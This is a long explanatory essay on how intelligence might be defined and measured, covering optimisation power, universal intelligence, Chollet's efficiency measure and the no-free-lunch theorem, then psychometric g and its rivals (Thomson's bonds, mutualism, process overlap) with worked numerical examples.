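Any result looks impressive if we choose the ordering of outcomes afterwards. If we flip a coin 30 times and then declare the resulting sequence the best possible one, we have to credit the coin with 30 bits of optimisation power. *Draft introduction to optimization* describes the same trick for a system's whole path through its possible states, and calls the problem solved. Yudkowsky's own solution is to count the length of the goal's description. Specifying an arbitrary sequence of 30 flips takes about 30 bits, so saying that the coin "wanted" that sequence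 makes the description no shorter, whereas "Kasparov wants to win" takes a few words and helps predict thousands of games.

He adds that there must be no better description that leaves goals out. If a coin always lands heads, we can say so without giving it a desire for heads. He admits that this condition depends on the observer, since a sufficiently powerful mind might predict a human as we predict a machine, without mentioning goals. So the number of bits may be a fact about the world once the ordering is fixed, but whether it is useful to call something an optimiser depends partly on the observer.

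**The choice of baseline.** Counting the settings of the switches treats them all as equally likely. Suppose each switch is on 90% of the time when nobody touches it. Then all ten are on about 35% of the time by default, and getting all ten on counts as only 1.5 bits of optimisation. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) therefore assumes a default probability for each outcome, and calculates optimisation power from the default probability of an outcome at least as good.

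The default is hard to specify. We could compare the friend's driving with a car that turns at random at every junction, but we would have to set aside our expectation of a competent driver while keeping everything else we know about the city. People also tend to use their own abilities as the baseline. Yudkowsky thinks this is one reason they say machines aren't intelligent at all. A program can do far better than chance and still miss a solution that any human finds obvious.

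For single outcomes on one task, a higher-ranked result never gets fewer bits than a lower-ranked one, whatever the baseline. But when we compare a chess player with a driver, the baselines determine how many bits each result is worth. This is a problem because a measure of intelligence is supposed to make such comparisons.

**Results and skill.** A critic of the measure imagines two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first counts as vastly more optimisation power, although both are equally easy to press. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out that rich and powerful people also achieve unlikely things, and Yudkowsky answered that he didn't equate intelligence with bits of optimisation in a single domain.

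The measure also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers two ways to include this, and neither works. With one, the result changes if we add a terrible outcome that could never happen. With the other, the number of bits doubles if we double the scores for how good each outcome is, even though the unit for those scores is arbitrary.

### From one domain to many

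*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Cross-domain" excludes Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov, because it could only play chess. This criterion also separates people from bees and beavers. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. "Efficient" separates people from natural selection, which works in many domains but needs far more time and computation to find a design.

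This is a reasonable description of what people have in mind, but to turn it into a measure, someone would still have to say where one domain ends and another begins, and how to weigh speed against breadth. In the discussion *How to measure optimisation power*, participants disagreed about whether the number of bits already accounts for the computation used. One argued that it does, since an AI that spends all its time calculating will achieve less.

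Yudkowsky does not insist on his definition. He compares it to defining fire as the release of phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. That definition was a theory about fire, and it turned out to be false.

### Does a ball rolling downhill count?

In 2020 the researcher Alex Flint proposed defining an optimising system by how the whole system behaves over time. Such a system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from any starting point in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it along the way. Flint doesn't look for a separate part that does the optimising, and treats builders and the house they are building, for example, as one system.

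One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by making (x² − 2)² as small as possible. At each step it works out the slope of this function and moves x downhill. If x starts at 1 and each step is 0.05 times the slope, x goes to 1.2, then 1.33, then 1.39, and settles at 1.414. If someone changes x to 2 while the program is running, the next step takes x back to 1.2 and the program still finds the answer. If someone changes x to 3, the next step overshoots to −1.2 and the program settles at −1.414, so x = 3 lies outside the basin for the positive root.

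A ball in a valley meets this definition too. If you push it partway up the side, it rolls back to the bottom. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but doesn't meet the definition, because it can't put spilled water back.

Readers found many other things that seem to meet the definition. The temperature of a metal bar evens out from almost any starting pattern, and a program that keeps setting a number to zero will undo any change to that number. Adding irrelevant variables that always return to zero can also make a system look like a stronger optimiser, because it enlarges the basin but not the target. How strongly a system optimises therefore depends on how we describe its states.

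Flint can accept the ball and the metal bar as examples of optimisation because he was defining optimisation in general, not intelligence. His definition is more useful for asking which disturbances a system can overcome. A ball rolling down a hill stays in a dip halfway down, while a hiker climbs out and carries on. A driver can also be given a new destination, but someone would have to reshape the valley to change where the ball ends up.

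### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to define an agent's ability to achieve goals in any environment that a computer could simulate. An agent here is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. Its intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and Σ means we add up the results for every environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward we expect the agent to get in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so it measures how complex the environment is. An environment whose shortest program is one bit longer counts half as much.

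Suppose there are only two environments, each with a left and a right button. In one, the left button always gives a reward, and in the other, the rewarded button alternates. One agent always presses left. Another learns by experimenting, so it misses some rewards in both environments.

| | Left always pays (K = 3, weight 1/8) | Paying button alternates (K = 5, weight 1/32) | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
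| Stubborn agent | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.141 |
| Learner | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.138 |

The stubborn agent scores slightly higher because the environment that suits it has four times the weight. The full formula includes every other computable environment, and always pressing left would score very badly in many of them. An agent therefore needs breadth to score well, and nobody has to list the domains.

Computer scientists have proved that no program can find the length of the shortest program in every possible case, so K is uncomputable and no one can calculate the full score. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that their definition would need more work before it could be used as a practical test. But a quantity can be well defined even if it is hard to compute, and researchers can estimate this one by testing an agent on a large random sample of programs, with shorter programs more likely to be chosen. Legg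 later helped develop such a test, called AIQ.

A worse problem is that K depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the reference machine that runs the programs. Suppose that in a different language the alternating environment takes 3 bits and the other takes 5. The stubborn agent's score falls to 0.094 and the learner's is 0.128, so the learner now counts as more intelligent. Switching languages changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, so theorists often ignore the choice, but Legg and Hutter's formula gives most weight to the shortest programs, where such a change makes the most difference.

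Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that for any agent a computer could run, even the stubborn one, some reference machine gives it a score as close as we like to the maximum. They concluded that the measure is subjective.

A defender can answer that such machines are rigged. The designer has to build the favoured agent's behaviour into the language, and nobody would choose that language for any other purpose. Scores based on two ordinary programming languages would probably differ much less. This is a good reason to trust the measure when one agent beats another under every ordinary language, but it doesn't give us a single correct scale. To exclude rigged machines in general, we would need to say which machines are simple, and that also requires a reference machine.

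### Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency

The computer scientist François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence. A programmer can give a machine skill by writing the solution into it, or by training it on nearly every case it will meet. In 2019 he proposed that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. A simplified version of his formula for one task is:

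efficiency = difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The difficulty of generalising is how far the task goes beyond what the system has already seen. A lookup table that has stored every answer scores zero because it doesn't have to generalise. Suppose three programs learn a new card game to the same standard, and the difficulty is 60 units.

| Program | Prior knowledge | Experience | Efficiency |
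|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 60 ÷ 30 = 2 |
| B | 10 | 110 | 60 ÷ 120 = 0.5 |
| C | 50 | 10 | 60 ÷ 60 = 1 |

Program C needs the least practice, but largely because its programmer built in a lot of knowledge about card games. Program A achieves more with the knowledge and practice it is given, so it counts as more intelligent.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, holds a similar view. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that LeCun quotes a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget that defines intelligence as "what you do when you don't know".

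The weak point of Chollet's measure is the column for prior knowledge. If we had missed most of what C's programmer put in and recorded 10 instead of 50, C would score 3 and come first. Prior knowledge is easy to misjudge in real systems. A language model was trained on much of the internet, and nobody can say exactly how much of that is relevant to a given puzzle. People have learned a great deal by adulthood, and they also inherit the results of evolution. Chollet's full definition measures knowledge and difficulty by the length of programs, so it has the same problems with computability and reference machines as Legg and Hutter's.

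His best reply is that a test can avoid most of the accounting by relying only on knowledge that all test takers have. ARC is meant to require only a few basic ideas that children acquire early, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. This makes the test fairer, but it still depends on human ideas, even though his definition of intelligence does not. An intelligent system that had never dealt with separate objects would do badly. Chollet accepts this because he thinks researchers should compare AI with human intelligence.

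### The no-free-lunch theorem

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published a proof that no search method is better than any other across all problems. Theorems like this one might seem to rule out any definition of general intelligence.

There are three boxes in a row. Each either holds a prize or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. You may open two boxes, and you want to find as many prizes as possible. With the fixed method, you open the left box and then the middle one. With the clever method, you also start on the left, but then you assume that prizes come in clusters. If the left box has a prize, you open the middle box next to it, and if not, you move away to the right box. In the table, 1 stands for a prize and 0 for an empty box.

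| Left, middle, right | Fixed method finds | Clever method finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 1 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Both methods find one prize on average, and so does every other method that opens two different boxes. Whatever the left box contains, each of the other boxes has a prize in exactly half of the remaining arrangements, so seeing inside the left box doesn't help you predict what is in the others.

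The theorem depends on giving every arrangement equal weight. If prizes cluster, so that 0 1 0 and 1 0 1 never occur, the fixed method still averages 1 over the six remaining arrangements. The clever method averages 7/6, and it is better in any world where its assumption is true.

In larger problems, giving everything equal weight means assuming that the world is almost pure noise. A black-and-white image chosen at random from all those 100 pixels wide and 100 high would almost certainly look like the static on an old television. On average over all such images, no method can guess a hidden pixel better than a coin flip. But in photographs, neighbouring pixels are usually alike. Yudkowsky makes the same point when he says that the no-free-lunch theorems show cognition to be impossible in a universe of maximum entropy, one with no order to exploit. Our universe has a lot of order. Legg and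 Hutter's measure also avoids the theorem, because it gives simple environments more weight than complex ones.

The theorem shows that no one can learn without making assumptions, but it doesn't require those assumptions to be narrow. "Prizes cluster in this row of boxes" is a narrow assumption. "Things that are close together tend to be alike" is much broader, and helps with photographs, weather and ore deposits.

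### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In *EP20* (2025), an interview on the podcast The Information Bottleneck, Yann LeCun said that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", as quoted in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He thinks the phrase is a name for human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised. For example, he says people are terrible at chess because they don't have enough memory to search through many sequences of moves. He had made a similar argument at Columbia University, where he said that all the problems we can imagine are only the ones we can imagine, according to Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence*.

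Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise somewhat, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. But he said that brains are approximately Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any computation. He argued that such an architecture can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He was also more struck by the fact that people invented chess than by their imperfect play.

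In February 2026 LeCun and three colleagues answered him in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines, but argue that this wouldn't matter even if it were true, because people have limited time, memory and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They add that people feel general because they can't see which problems are beyond them.

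Hassabis's distinction is correct, but his argument from Turing machines proves too little. A cheap computer from the 1980s could also run any program, given unlimited time and memory. Learning requires finding the right program, not just being able to run it. If being able to run every program makes a system general, then almost every computer is general, and generality is no evidence of intelligence.

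The argument in Goldfeder and colleagues has the opposite fault. There are 1,024 strings of ten bits, so there are 2^1,024 rules that answer yes or no to each string. Fewer than 2^101 of these rules can be described in 100 bits or less, and the rest are mostly random lists of answers with no pattern to learn. Any system that relies on short descriptions will cover almost none of the rules, and this is true of people, mice and any machine anyone could build. So we can't judge whether people are more general than mice by the share of all possible problems each can solve.

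The two sides disagree less than it seems. Both accept that people learn a remarkable range of things and that nobody can learn everything, so much of the dispute is about what "general" should mean. Goldfeder and colleagues call it contradictory to describe human intelligence as general in a limited sense, but people often use the word this way, as when they call a shop that doesn't sell everything a general store.

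Their chess example is also weaker than it looks. They write that Magnus Carlsen, often considered the greatest player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, not objectively, since computers easily beat him. But comparing him to a computer only changes the baseline. He would win practically every game against an opponent who chose legal moves at random. Without a baseline, calling him bad at chess makes no more sense than calling him good at it.

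Goldfeder and colleagues have a better argument, based on limited resources. A system that divides a fixed amount of effort among more tasks has less for each one. Training a neural network on several tasks can make it worse at some of them, which researchers call negative transfer. AlphaFold made its breakthrough in predicting the shapes of proteins because its designers focused on that one problem. These are good reasons to expect the best system for a particular job to be a specialist. But the effort doesn't have to be divided if the tasks have something in common. A person who learns algebra can use it in both engineering and finance, and Goldfeder and colleagues grant that training on several tasks can help when they share a structure. How often this happens is an empirical question that can't be settled with the no-free-lunch theorem.

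Instead of general intelligence, they propose that researchers aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence". A system has this if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills. This definition still refers to people, although they criticise others for using human ability as the standard. It also depends on which tasks count as useful, which they don't specify. By measuring only speed, they drop Chollet's correction for what a system already knows. In the card-game example, if each unit of experience takes the same time, program C, whose programmer had told it the most about card games, learns fastest.

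## Is there one property behind human test scores?

People who do better than average on one mental test tend to do better than average on others, even when the tests look very different. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is probably also better than average at rotating shapes in their head. The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported this pattern for school subjects in 1904, and psychologists call it the positive manifold. Hardly anyone disputes that it exists, but people disagree about whether a single property causes it.

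### Spearman's model

Spearman thought that every test draws on a general ability, which he called g, and on something specific to that test. In modern notation, a person's score on test i is

xᵢ = λᵢg + sᵢ

Here x and g each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The test's loading, λ, is the correlation between the test and g. The last term, s, covers specific skill and luck, and is uncorrelated with g and with the specific parts of other tests. Since two tests have only g in common, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings. Suppose vocabulary has a loading of 0.8, number series 0.7 and shape rotation 0.6.

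| Pair of tests | Loadings | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and number series | 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Vocabulary and shape rotation | 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Number series and shape rotation | 0.7 × 0.6 | 0.42 |

Psychologists can observe the correlations but not g, so they have to infer the loadings from the correlations. Multiplying vocabulary's two correlations and dividing by the correlation between the other two tests gives 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64, and the square root of 0.64 is vocabulary's loading, 0.8. Factor analysis is a family of methods that describe many correlated measurements with a few underlying quantities.

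Three tests can't do much to refute the model, because most sets of three positive correlations fit some set of loadings. A fourth test makes the model easier to refute, because certain products of correlations must then be equal. Suppose the fourth is a memory test with a loading of 0.5, so that it must correlate with the other three at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. The vocabulary-rotation correlation times the series-memory correlation is then 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168, and the vocabulary-memory correlation times the series-rotation correlation is 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168.

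Spearman's data nearly passed checks of this kind, but data from larger and more varied sets of tests failed them, as the statistician Cosma Shalizi recounts in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007). For instance, two vocabulary tests correlate more strongly than g alone can explain. Psychologists therefore added more factors. The usual model today has g at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised knowledge (using what one has learned) below it, and narrow skills at the bottom.

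Squaring the loadings in the example gives g's share of each test's variation: 64%, 49% and 36%, or about 50% on average. For real tests, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives a typical figure of 40 to 60%, while Shalizi thinks a third is more usual. They may differ partly because they are counting different things. Krakauer's figure is for the first principal component, the weighted total of the scores that accounts for as much of their variation as possible. In the three-test example, this total accounts for 66% of the variation, not 50%, because it also includes some of what is specific to each test. Other figures cover only the variation that tests share, which excludes specific skills and measurement error. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a pseudonymous reply to Shalizi, reports that g accounts for 59% of this shared variation in one test battery, and nine narrower factors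 account for the rest. By all these measures, g is the largest single factor but leaves much of the variation unexplained.

### Thomson's bonds

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice to show that correlations like Spearman's can arise without a general factor. In the mature version of his theory, the mind contains a great many small, independent elements, which he called bonds. A bond might be an inherited trait, a piece of information or a habit of thought. Each test uses a random sample of the bonds, and two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

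Suppose there are 100 bonds, and that being strong in one tells us nothing about strength in any other. Vocabulary uses 64 of them, number series 49 and shape rotation 36. Since vocabulary uses 64% of all bonds, on average it will use 64% of the 49 behind number series, which is about 31.4. The correlation is the number of shared bonds divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

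31.36 ÷ √(64 × 49) = 31.36 ÷ 56 = 0.56

The same calculation gives 0.48 and 0.42 for the other pairs, so on average Thomson's model produces exactly the correlations that Spearman's did.

If we add up all 100 of a person's bonds, the total correlates with the three tests at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the same as their loadings on g. Among people with the same total, the tests would on average not correlate. Statistically, the total therefore does everything that g does. But two people with the same total can have very different strengths, and nothing in either of them corresponds to the total except the bonds themselves.

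Shalizi ran a larger version on a computer. He gave 1,000 imaginary people 2,766 independent abilities and made up eleven tests, each adding together several hundred of those abilities. A single factor accounted for 48% of the variation in the scores, and a standard statistical check showed no need for a second. When he repeated the simulation a thousand times with new tests, a single factor accounted for 29% of the variation on average.

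Thomson's theory has problems of its own. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, list three that the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised:

- Some very narrow tests have high loadings, although a narrow test should use few bonds.
- Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly, while some tests that seem unrelated correlate strongly.
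- Brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and leaves the others intact, although losing shared bonds should weaken many abilities at once.

Shalizi adds that a single factor fits the model's scores too well, since real intelligence tests fail the check that his artificial ones passed. He offers the model only as a counterexample, so it has to be possible but doesn't have to be a serious account of thought.

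Realists reply that Thomson's theory still contains g, divided among the bonds. Tredoux (2025), in *A gaggle of g's*, argues that every bond must be able to help with any test, which makes each one a small unit of general ability. Chance alone doesn't produce the pattern, because Thomson had to assume that vocabulary draws on more bonds than rotation does, which amounts to giving the tests different loadings. That is a fair description of the mathematics, but the two theories aren't equivalent, because strengthening one bond would improve only the tests that use it, whereas strengthening Spearman's g would improve them all. Thomson himself wavered, granting in an obituary of Spearman that there was probably a general factor, then removing similar concessions from the last edition of his book in 1951.

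### Abilities that help each other grow

Thomson's bonds are fixed, but real abilities develop, and one can help another to develop. A child with a better short-term memory finds it easier to learn good strategies, and good strategies make her memory more efficient. Van der Maas and colleagues showed that this kind of mutual help, which they call mutualism, is enough to produce a positive manifold. They borrowed their equation from ecology, where it describes species that benefit one another:

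dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

The left side is how fast ability i grows. On the right, aᵢ sets the speed of growth, and Kᵢ is the level the ability would reach on its own, which might depend on the size or speed of some part of the brain. The first term makes growth fast at first and slows it to a stop as xᵢ approaches Kᵢ. The second term adds the help from all the other abilities, where Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i.

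An ability stops growing when it equals its own limit plus what the other abilities add to it: xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ. The main simulation had sixteen abilities with an average limit of 3, and every M was 0.05. If all sixteen limits are exactly 3, each ability levels off where x = 3 + 15 × 0.05 × x, so x = 12, four times the level it would have reached alone.

The limits varied independently, so a simulated person with a high limit for memory was no more likely to have a high limit for language. Even so, the final abilities of 1,000 simulated people correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted them well. This happened because, in the equation, a higher limit for one ability also raises all the others a little. Raising one ability's limit by 1 raises the final level of that ability by 1.14 and of each of the other fifteen by 0.19.

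Van der Maas and colleagues also ran a version with no mutual help in which the limits correlated at 0.5, as they might if one biological resource set them all. The results looked almost the same. In some cases, including this one, the two models are statistically equivalent, so we couldn't tell them apart even with unlimited data on adults' correlations. In *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis* (2014), the philosopher Kent Johnson examines the general problem that observed scores don't determine which hidden causes produced them.

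Real data need several factors, so the simulation with equal help between all abilities is too simple. But if abilities help each other strongly within a group (0.08) and weakly across groups (0.02), the model produces four group factors with a general factor above them. The model also explains why tests in the first three years of life predict almost nothing about scores at 18, because its adult levels depend on the limits and the mutual help, not on where each ability started or how fast it grew.

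### The bottleneck in attention

The psychologists Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed a third alternative, process overlap theory, in 2016. Like Thomson, they think each test uses a sample of mental processes. But in their theory, as *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* explains, tests sample some processes more often than others. Nearly every test uses a few executive processes, which control attention, while only some tests use processes for words or for shapes. Executive processes include ignoring distractions, switching between tasks and updating what one is holding in mind.

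These processes act as a bottleneck. Suppose someone has a 90% chance of handling the words in a verbal puzzle, but only a 50% chance of keeping track of its parts. If she needs to do both, her chance of solving it is 45%, and a perfect vocabulary would raise it only to 50%. Poor control of attention would hold her back in the same way on a puzzle about shapes, so her scores on the two would tend to fall together. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* says that on this theory, g is a composite of several broad abilities and not a psychological attribute.

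The theory is easier to test than Thomson's because it names the processes. Frischkorn and von Bastian (2021), in *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, looked for them in data from tasks that measured inhibition, switching and removing old information from memory. Being slower across the tasks was moderately associated with lower fluid intelligence, but differences specific to the executive processes were only weakly and inconsistently related to it. Either the tasks were poor measures of executive control, or the bottleneck is something more like speed. If it is a single general speed, the theory would be closer to Spearman's.

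### The charge of reification

In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould accused believers in g of reification, or mistaking an abstraction for a thing. He argued that they had calculated a summary of test scores and then treated it as something inside people's heads.

Shalizi makes the mathematical objection that a general factor must appear whenever a set of measurements all correlate positively with one another, and that it will correlate positively with each of them. When he generated random sets of positive correlations between five imaginary tests, a single factor described 47% of the variation on average. He also analysed ten features of cars and found that the leading factor was roughly the car's size. This factor summarises wheelbase, weight and engine size very well, but it isn't a physical part of the car. Borsboom (2006) similarly argues that a principal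 component can't cause test scores, because it is calculated from them.

This objection is right about components and about any argument that infers a single cause directly from a large first factor. But Shalizi built the positive correlations into his random examples. No theorem requires vocabulary to correlate with skill at rotating shapes, so that correlation still needs an explanation.

Shalizi argues that psychologists helped to create the correlations. They accept a new intelligence test only if it correlates with the old ones, so the general factor is bound to appear. As a result, the tests in use probably correlate with each other more than mental skills in general do. Curry, for example, discusses Kenyan children whose skill with herbal remedies did not correlate with their abstract reasoning. But selection can't be the whole explanation, because Spearman found the pattern in school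 subjects before there were any standard intelligence tests, and Shalizi himself says that almost any battery of mental tests will show it.

Realists also reply that there is nothing wrong with believing in hidden causes. Chemists believed in atoms before anyone could see one. Tredoux adds that if it is a mistake to reify g, Thomson made the same mistake with each of his many bonds. But this defends hidden causes in general and doesn't favour one hidden cause over many. g also lacks the kind of independent support that Perrin's thirteen counts gave to molecules. Researchers have proposed mental speed, working memory and the efficiency of certain brain networks as the single cause, but none is generally accepted.

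The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Shalizi allows that a single cause could exist, but he thinks factor analysis is no more evidence of it than a clock stopped at twelve is evidence that it is twelve o'clock. A contributor to the forum LessWrong, in *g, a statistical myth*, thinks Shalizi's critics overlook this concession, but also says that Shalizi would be more persuasive if he had a believable model of thought that fits the data and contains nothing like g. Mutualism is probably the best candidate so far.

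### Why a difference between people need not be a mechanism in a person

Even if factor analysis did pick out a single dimension on which people differ, it would not follow that each person has a mechanism corresponding to it. *What is causal about individual differences?* (Borsboom, 2015) explains that if John's score on g is 1, this means that 84% of the population score below him. Nobody could check this by scanning his brain or reading his genome, because it is a fact about how he compares with everyone else. The number of questions he answered correctly, by contrast, does not depend on how anyone else did.

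John's score could therefore fall from 1 to 0 either because his abilities were damaged or because everyone else's improved while his stayed the same. Borsboom compares this to the 2014 Tour de France. Vincenzo Nibali won the yellow jersey, but he could have lost it without riding any slower if somebody else had ridden faster. Similarly, average results on intelligence tests rose a great deal during the 20th century, so a performance that was average in 1930 would earn a lower IQ today.

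A pattern between people can even be the reverse of the pattern within each of them. Fast typists usually make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but any one typist makes more mistakes when she speeds up. Factor analysis of a group can also mislead us about the individuals in it. In simulations, the psychologist Peter Molenaar and colleagues gave each simulated person a different structure of abilities, with one factor for some and two or more for others, and a model with one or two factors still fitted the group very well.

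Borsboom finds it unsatisfying for psychologists to talk only about differences between people, because someone who looks for genes for intelligence, or for its basis in the brain, is looking for something inside individuals. He argues that the factor model doesn't show there is such a thing, so these researchers need separate evidence. Godman and Bellander, in *Latent Variables, Psychological Constructs, and The Prospect of Scientific Kinds in Psychology*, see the same tension. Quantities such as g are good candidates for scientific kinds if those kinds only have to help with prediction, but weaker ones if psychological kinds have to belong to persons. Serpico (2018), in *What kind of kind is intelligence?*, denies that general intelligence is a natural kind.

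This also limits what test scores can show about Yudkowsky's comparison of humans with other species, because factor analysis can detect only what varies. If every healthy person had the same powerful mechanism for solving new problems, and had it equally, it would add nothing to g, just as having two lungs doesn't explain why some people run faster than others. So a single factor in human scores would not be the "one trick" behind farming and rocketry, and the absence of one would not show that there is no such trick.

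### Does g depend on which tests people take?

*Just one g* (Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues, 2004) extracted a general factor from each of three different test batteries taken by the same 436 adults, and found that the three factors correlated at 0.99 or higher. This result contradicts an argument some psychologists had made against general intelligence, which was that each set of tests would produce its own general factor. On that view, a factor from mostly verbal questions might have little to do with one from questions about shapes.

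*Still just 1 g* (2008) repeated the study with five batteries and a very different group, 500 Dutch seamen. These batteries had few verbal tests and many tests of perception and dexterity. The general factors correlated at 0.95 or more, except in comparisons with one battery of four very similar kinds of shape puzzle, where the lowest correlation was 0.77. A battery made up of one kind of task gives a distorted version of the general factor, so the tests need to be varied.

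These correlations are between the estimated factors, after specific skills and measurement error have been removed, so a person's actual scores on two batteries would agree less closely. The result still refutes the idea that g is an accident of who wrote the test. But like the agreement between Regnault's air thermometers, it shows that the measurements are consistent without showing what causes them.

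The result doesn't refute Thomson either. In his model, the general factor of any large and varied battery comes close to the total of all a person's bonds, so two such batteries should agree almost perfectly. Under mutualism, they should also agree this closely if the abilities in both batteries strengthened each other as they developed.

It is also unclear what g consists of. *More than just 1 g* notes that fluid reasoning is the broad ability closest to g, but that the individual tests with the highest loadings are often tests of acquired knowledge. This is puzzling if g is simply the ability to reason about new problems, because reasoning tests should then have the highest loadings. A realist can say that people work out the meanings of most words from context, so a vocabulary test samples years of past reasoning. A defender of mutualism can say that knowledge has benefited most from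 other abilities. Both explanations are plausible, but neither theory predicted the result.

### Genes, schooling and training

Correlations between adults' scores fit all the theories, so better evidence has to come from causes that change the scores. The theories differ about what should happen when one part improves.

| Theory | Why scores correlate | What improving one part should do |
|---|---|---|
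| One general ability | Every test draws on it | Improving g helps with every test, and improving a specific skill helps only with its own |
| Sampling | Tests share small elements | Helps with the tests that use the element |
| Mutualism | Abilities help each other grow | Helps other abilities a little, over years |
| Process overlap | Most tests need the same control of attention | Helps widely if the part is an executive process, and otherwise narrowly |

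**Genes.** Haworth et al. (2009) report that dozens of studies of families, twins and adopted children have found differences in g to be substantially heritable, meaning that genetic differences account for a good part of the differences between people in the population studied. Shalizi argues that heritability doesn't make a quantity meaningful. Height and blood fat levels are both heritable, so their sum is heritable too, but nobody thinks the sum is a real trait.

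Evidence that the same genes affect different abilities is more relevant. In 2021 Javier de la Fuente and colleagues analysed DNA data from very large samples and found that a single genetic factor accounted for an average of 58% of the genetic variation in seven cognitive tests, though the share varied widely between tests. This counts against the idea that mental abilities are entirely separate, but Spearman's theory isn't the only one that could explain it. A gene that affected one of Thomson's bonds would affect every test that used that bond, and under mutualism a gene that improved only memory would eventually improve everything that memory helps.

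**Growth.** If mutualism is right, and abilities start out independent and become linked by helping one another, g should get stronger as children grow up. The psychologist Gilles Gignac tested this in *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) with data from 5,200 people aged two and a half to 90. The strength of g rose slightly up to about the age of ten, but much or all of the increase seemed to come from age groups taking different numbers of tests. Gignac concluded that the data did not confirm mutualism, though he noted important limitations. The study compared different people at different ages, and most of the linking could happen before children are old enough to test properly.

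Studies that follow the same people over time have supported the theory more. Rogier Kievit and colleagues tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who began with better vocabularies improved more in reasoning, and those who began with better reasoning improved more in vocabulary. A model in which the two abilities helped each other grow fitted these results better than one in which g drove both changes. A later study of children aged six to eight found a similar pattern. These studies were observational, so something the researchers didn't measure, such as a good school, could have helped people with better vocabularies improve more in reasoning.

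A 2018 review by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ by about one to five points. Some of the studies used changes in the school leaving age, which gave one group of children more schooling than another for reasons unrelated to their ability. But IQ can rise without g rising. Ritchie and two colleagues had earlier examined 1,091 Scots who took an intelligence test at 11 and ten different tests at about 70. After allowing for the scores at 11, they found that education went with better results on particular tests. A direct link to those tests fitted the data better than an effect on g that spread to all ten.

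Someone who believes in a general ability can easily accept this by saying that school teaches skills without changing g. It is harder to reconcile with mutualism, in which lasting gains in some skills should gradually improve the others. Those improvements might be too small to detect, since in the simulation each of the other abilities gained only a sixth as much as the one that improved directly.

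**Training.** In 2010 Adrian Owen and colleagues published a trial in which 11,430 people practised mental exercises on a computer several times a week for six weeks. They got better at the exercises, but not at other tests, even ones that used closely related skills. Later reviews of working memory training similarly found that people improve at the trained task and tasks much like it, and that the apparent gains in reasoning mostly disappear when the comparison group has also done some demanding activity.

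These trials show that the exercises did not raise a general ability, but such an ability could still exist. The results are a bigger problem for the view that working memory is the common cause, unless practice improves people's scores without enlarging working memory itself. Mutualism can also account for them. In its equation, the final level of an ability doesn't depend on its level at any earlier time, so if practice raises a skill without raising its limit, the gain will fade and the other abilities will stay where they were. If mutualism is defended this way, short training trials can't count as evidence for or against it.

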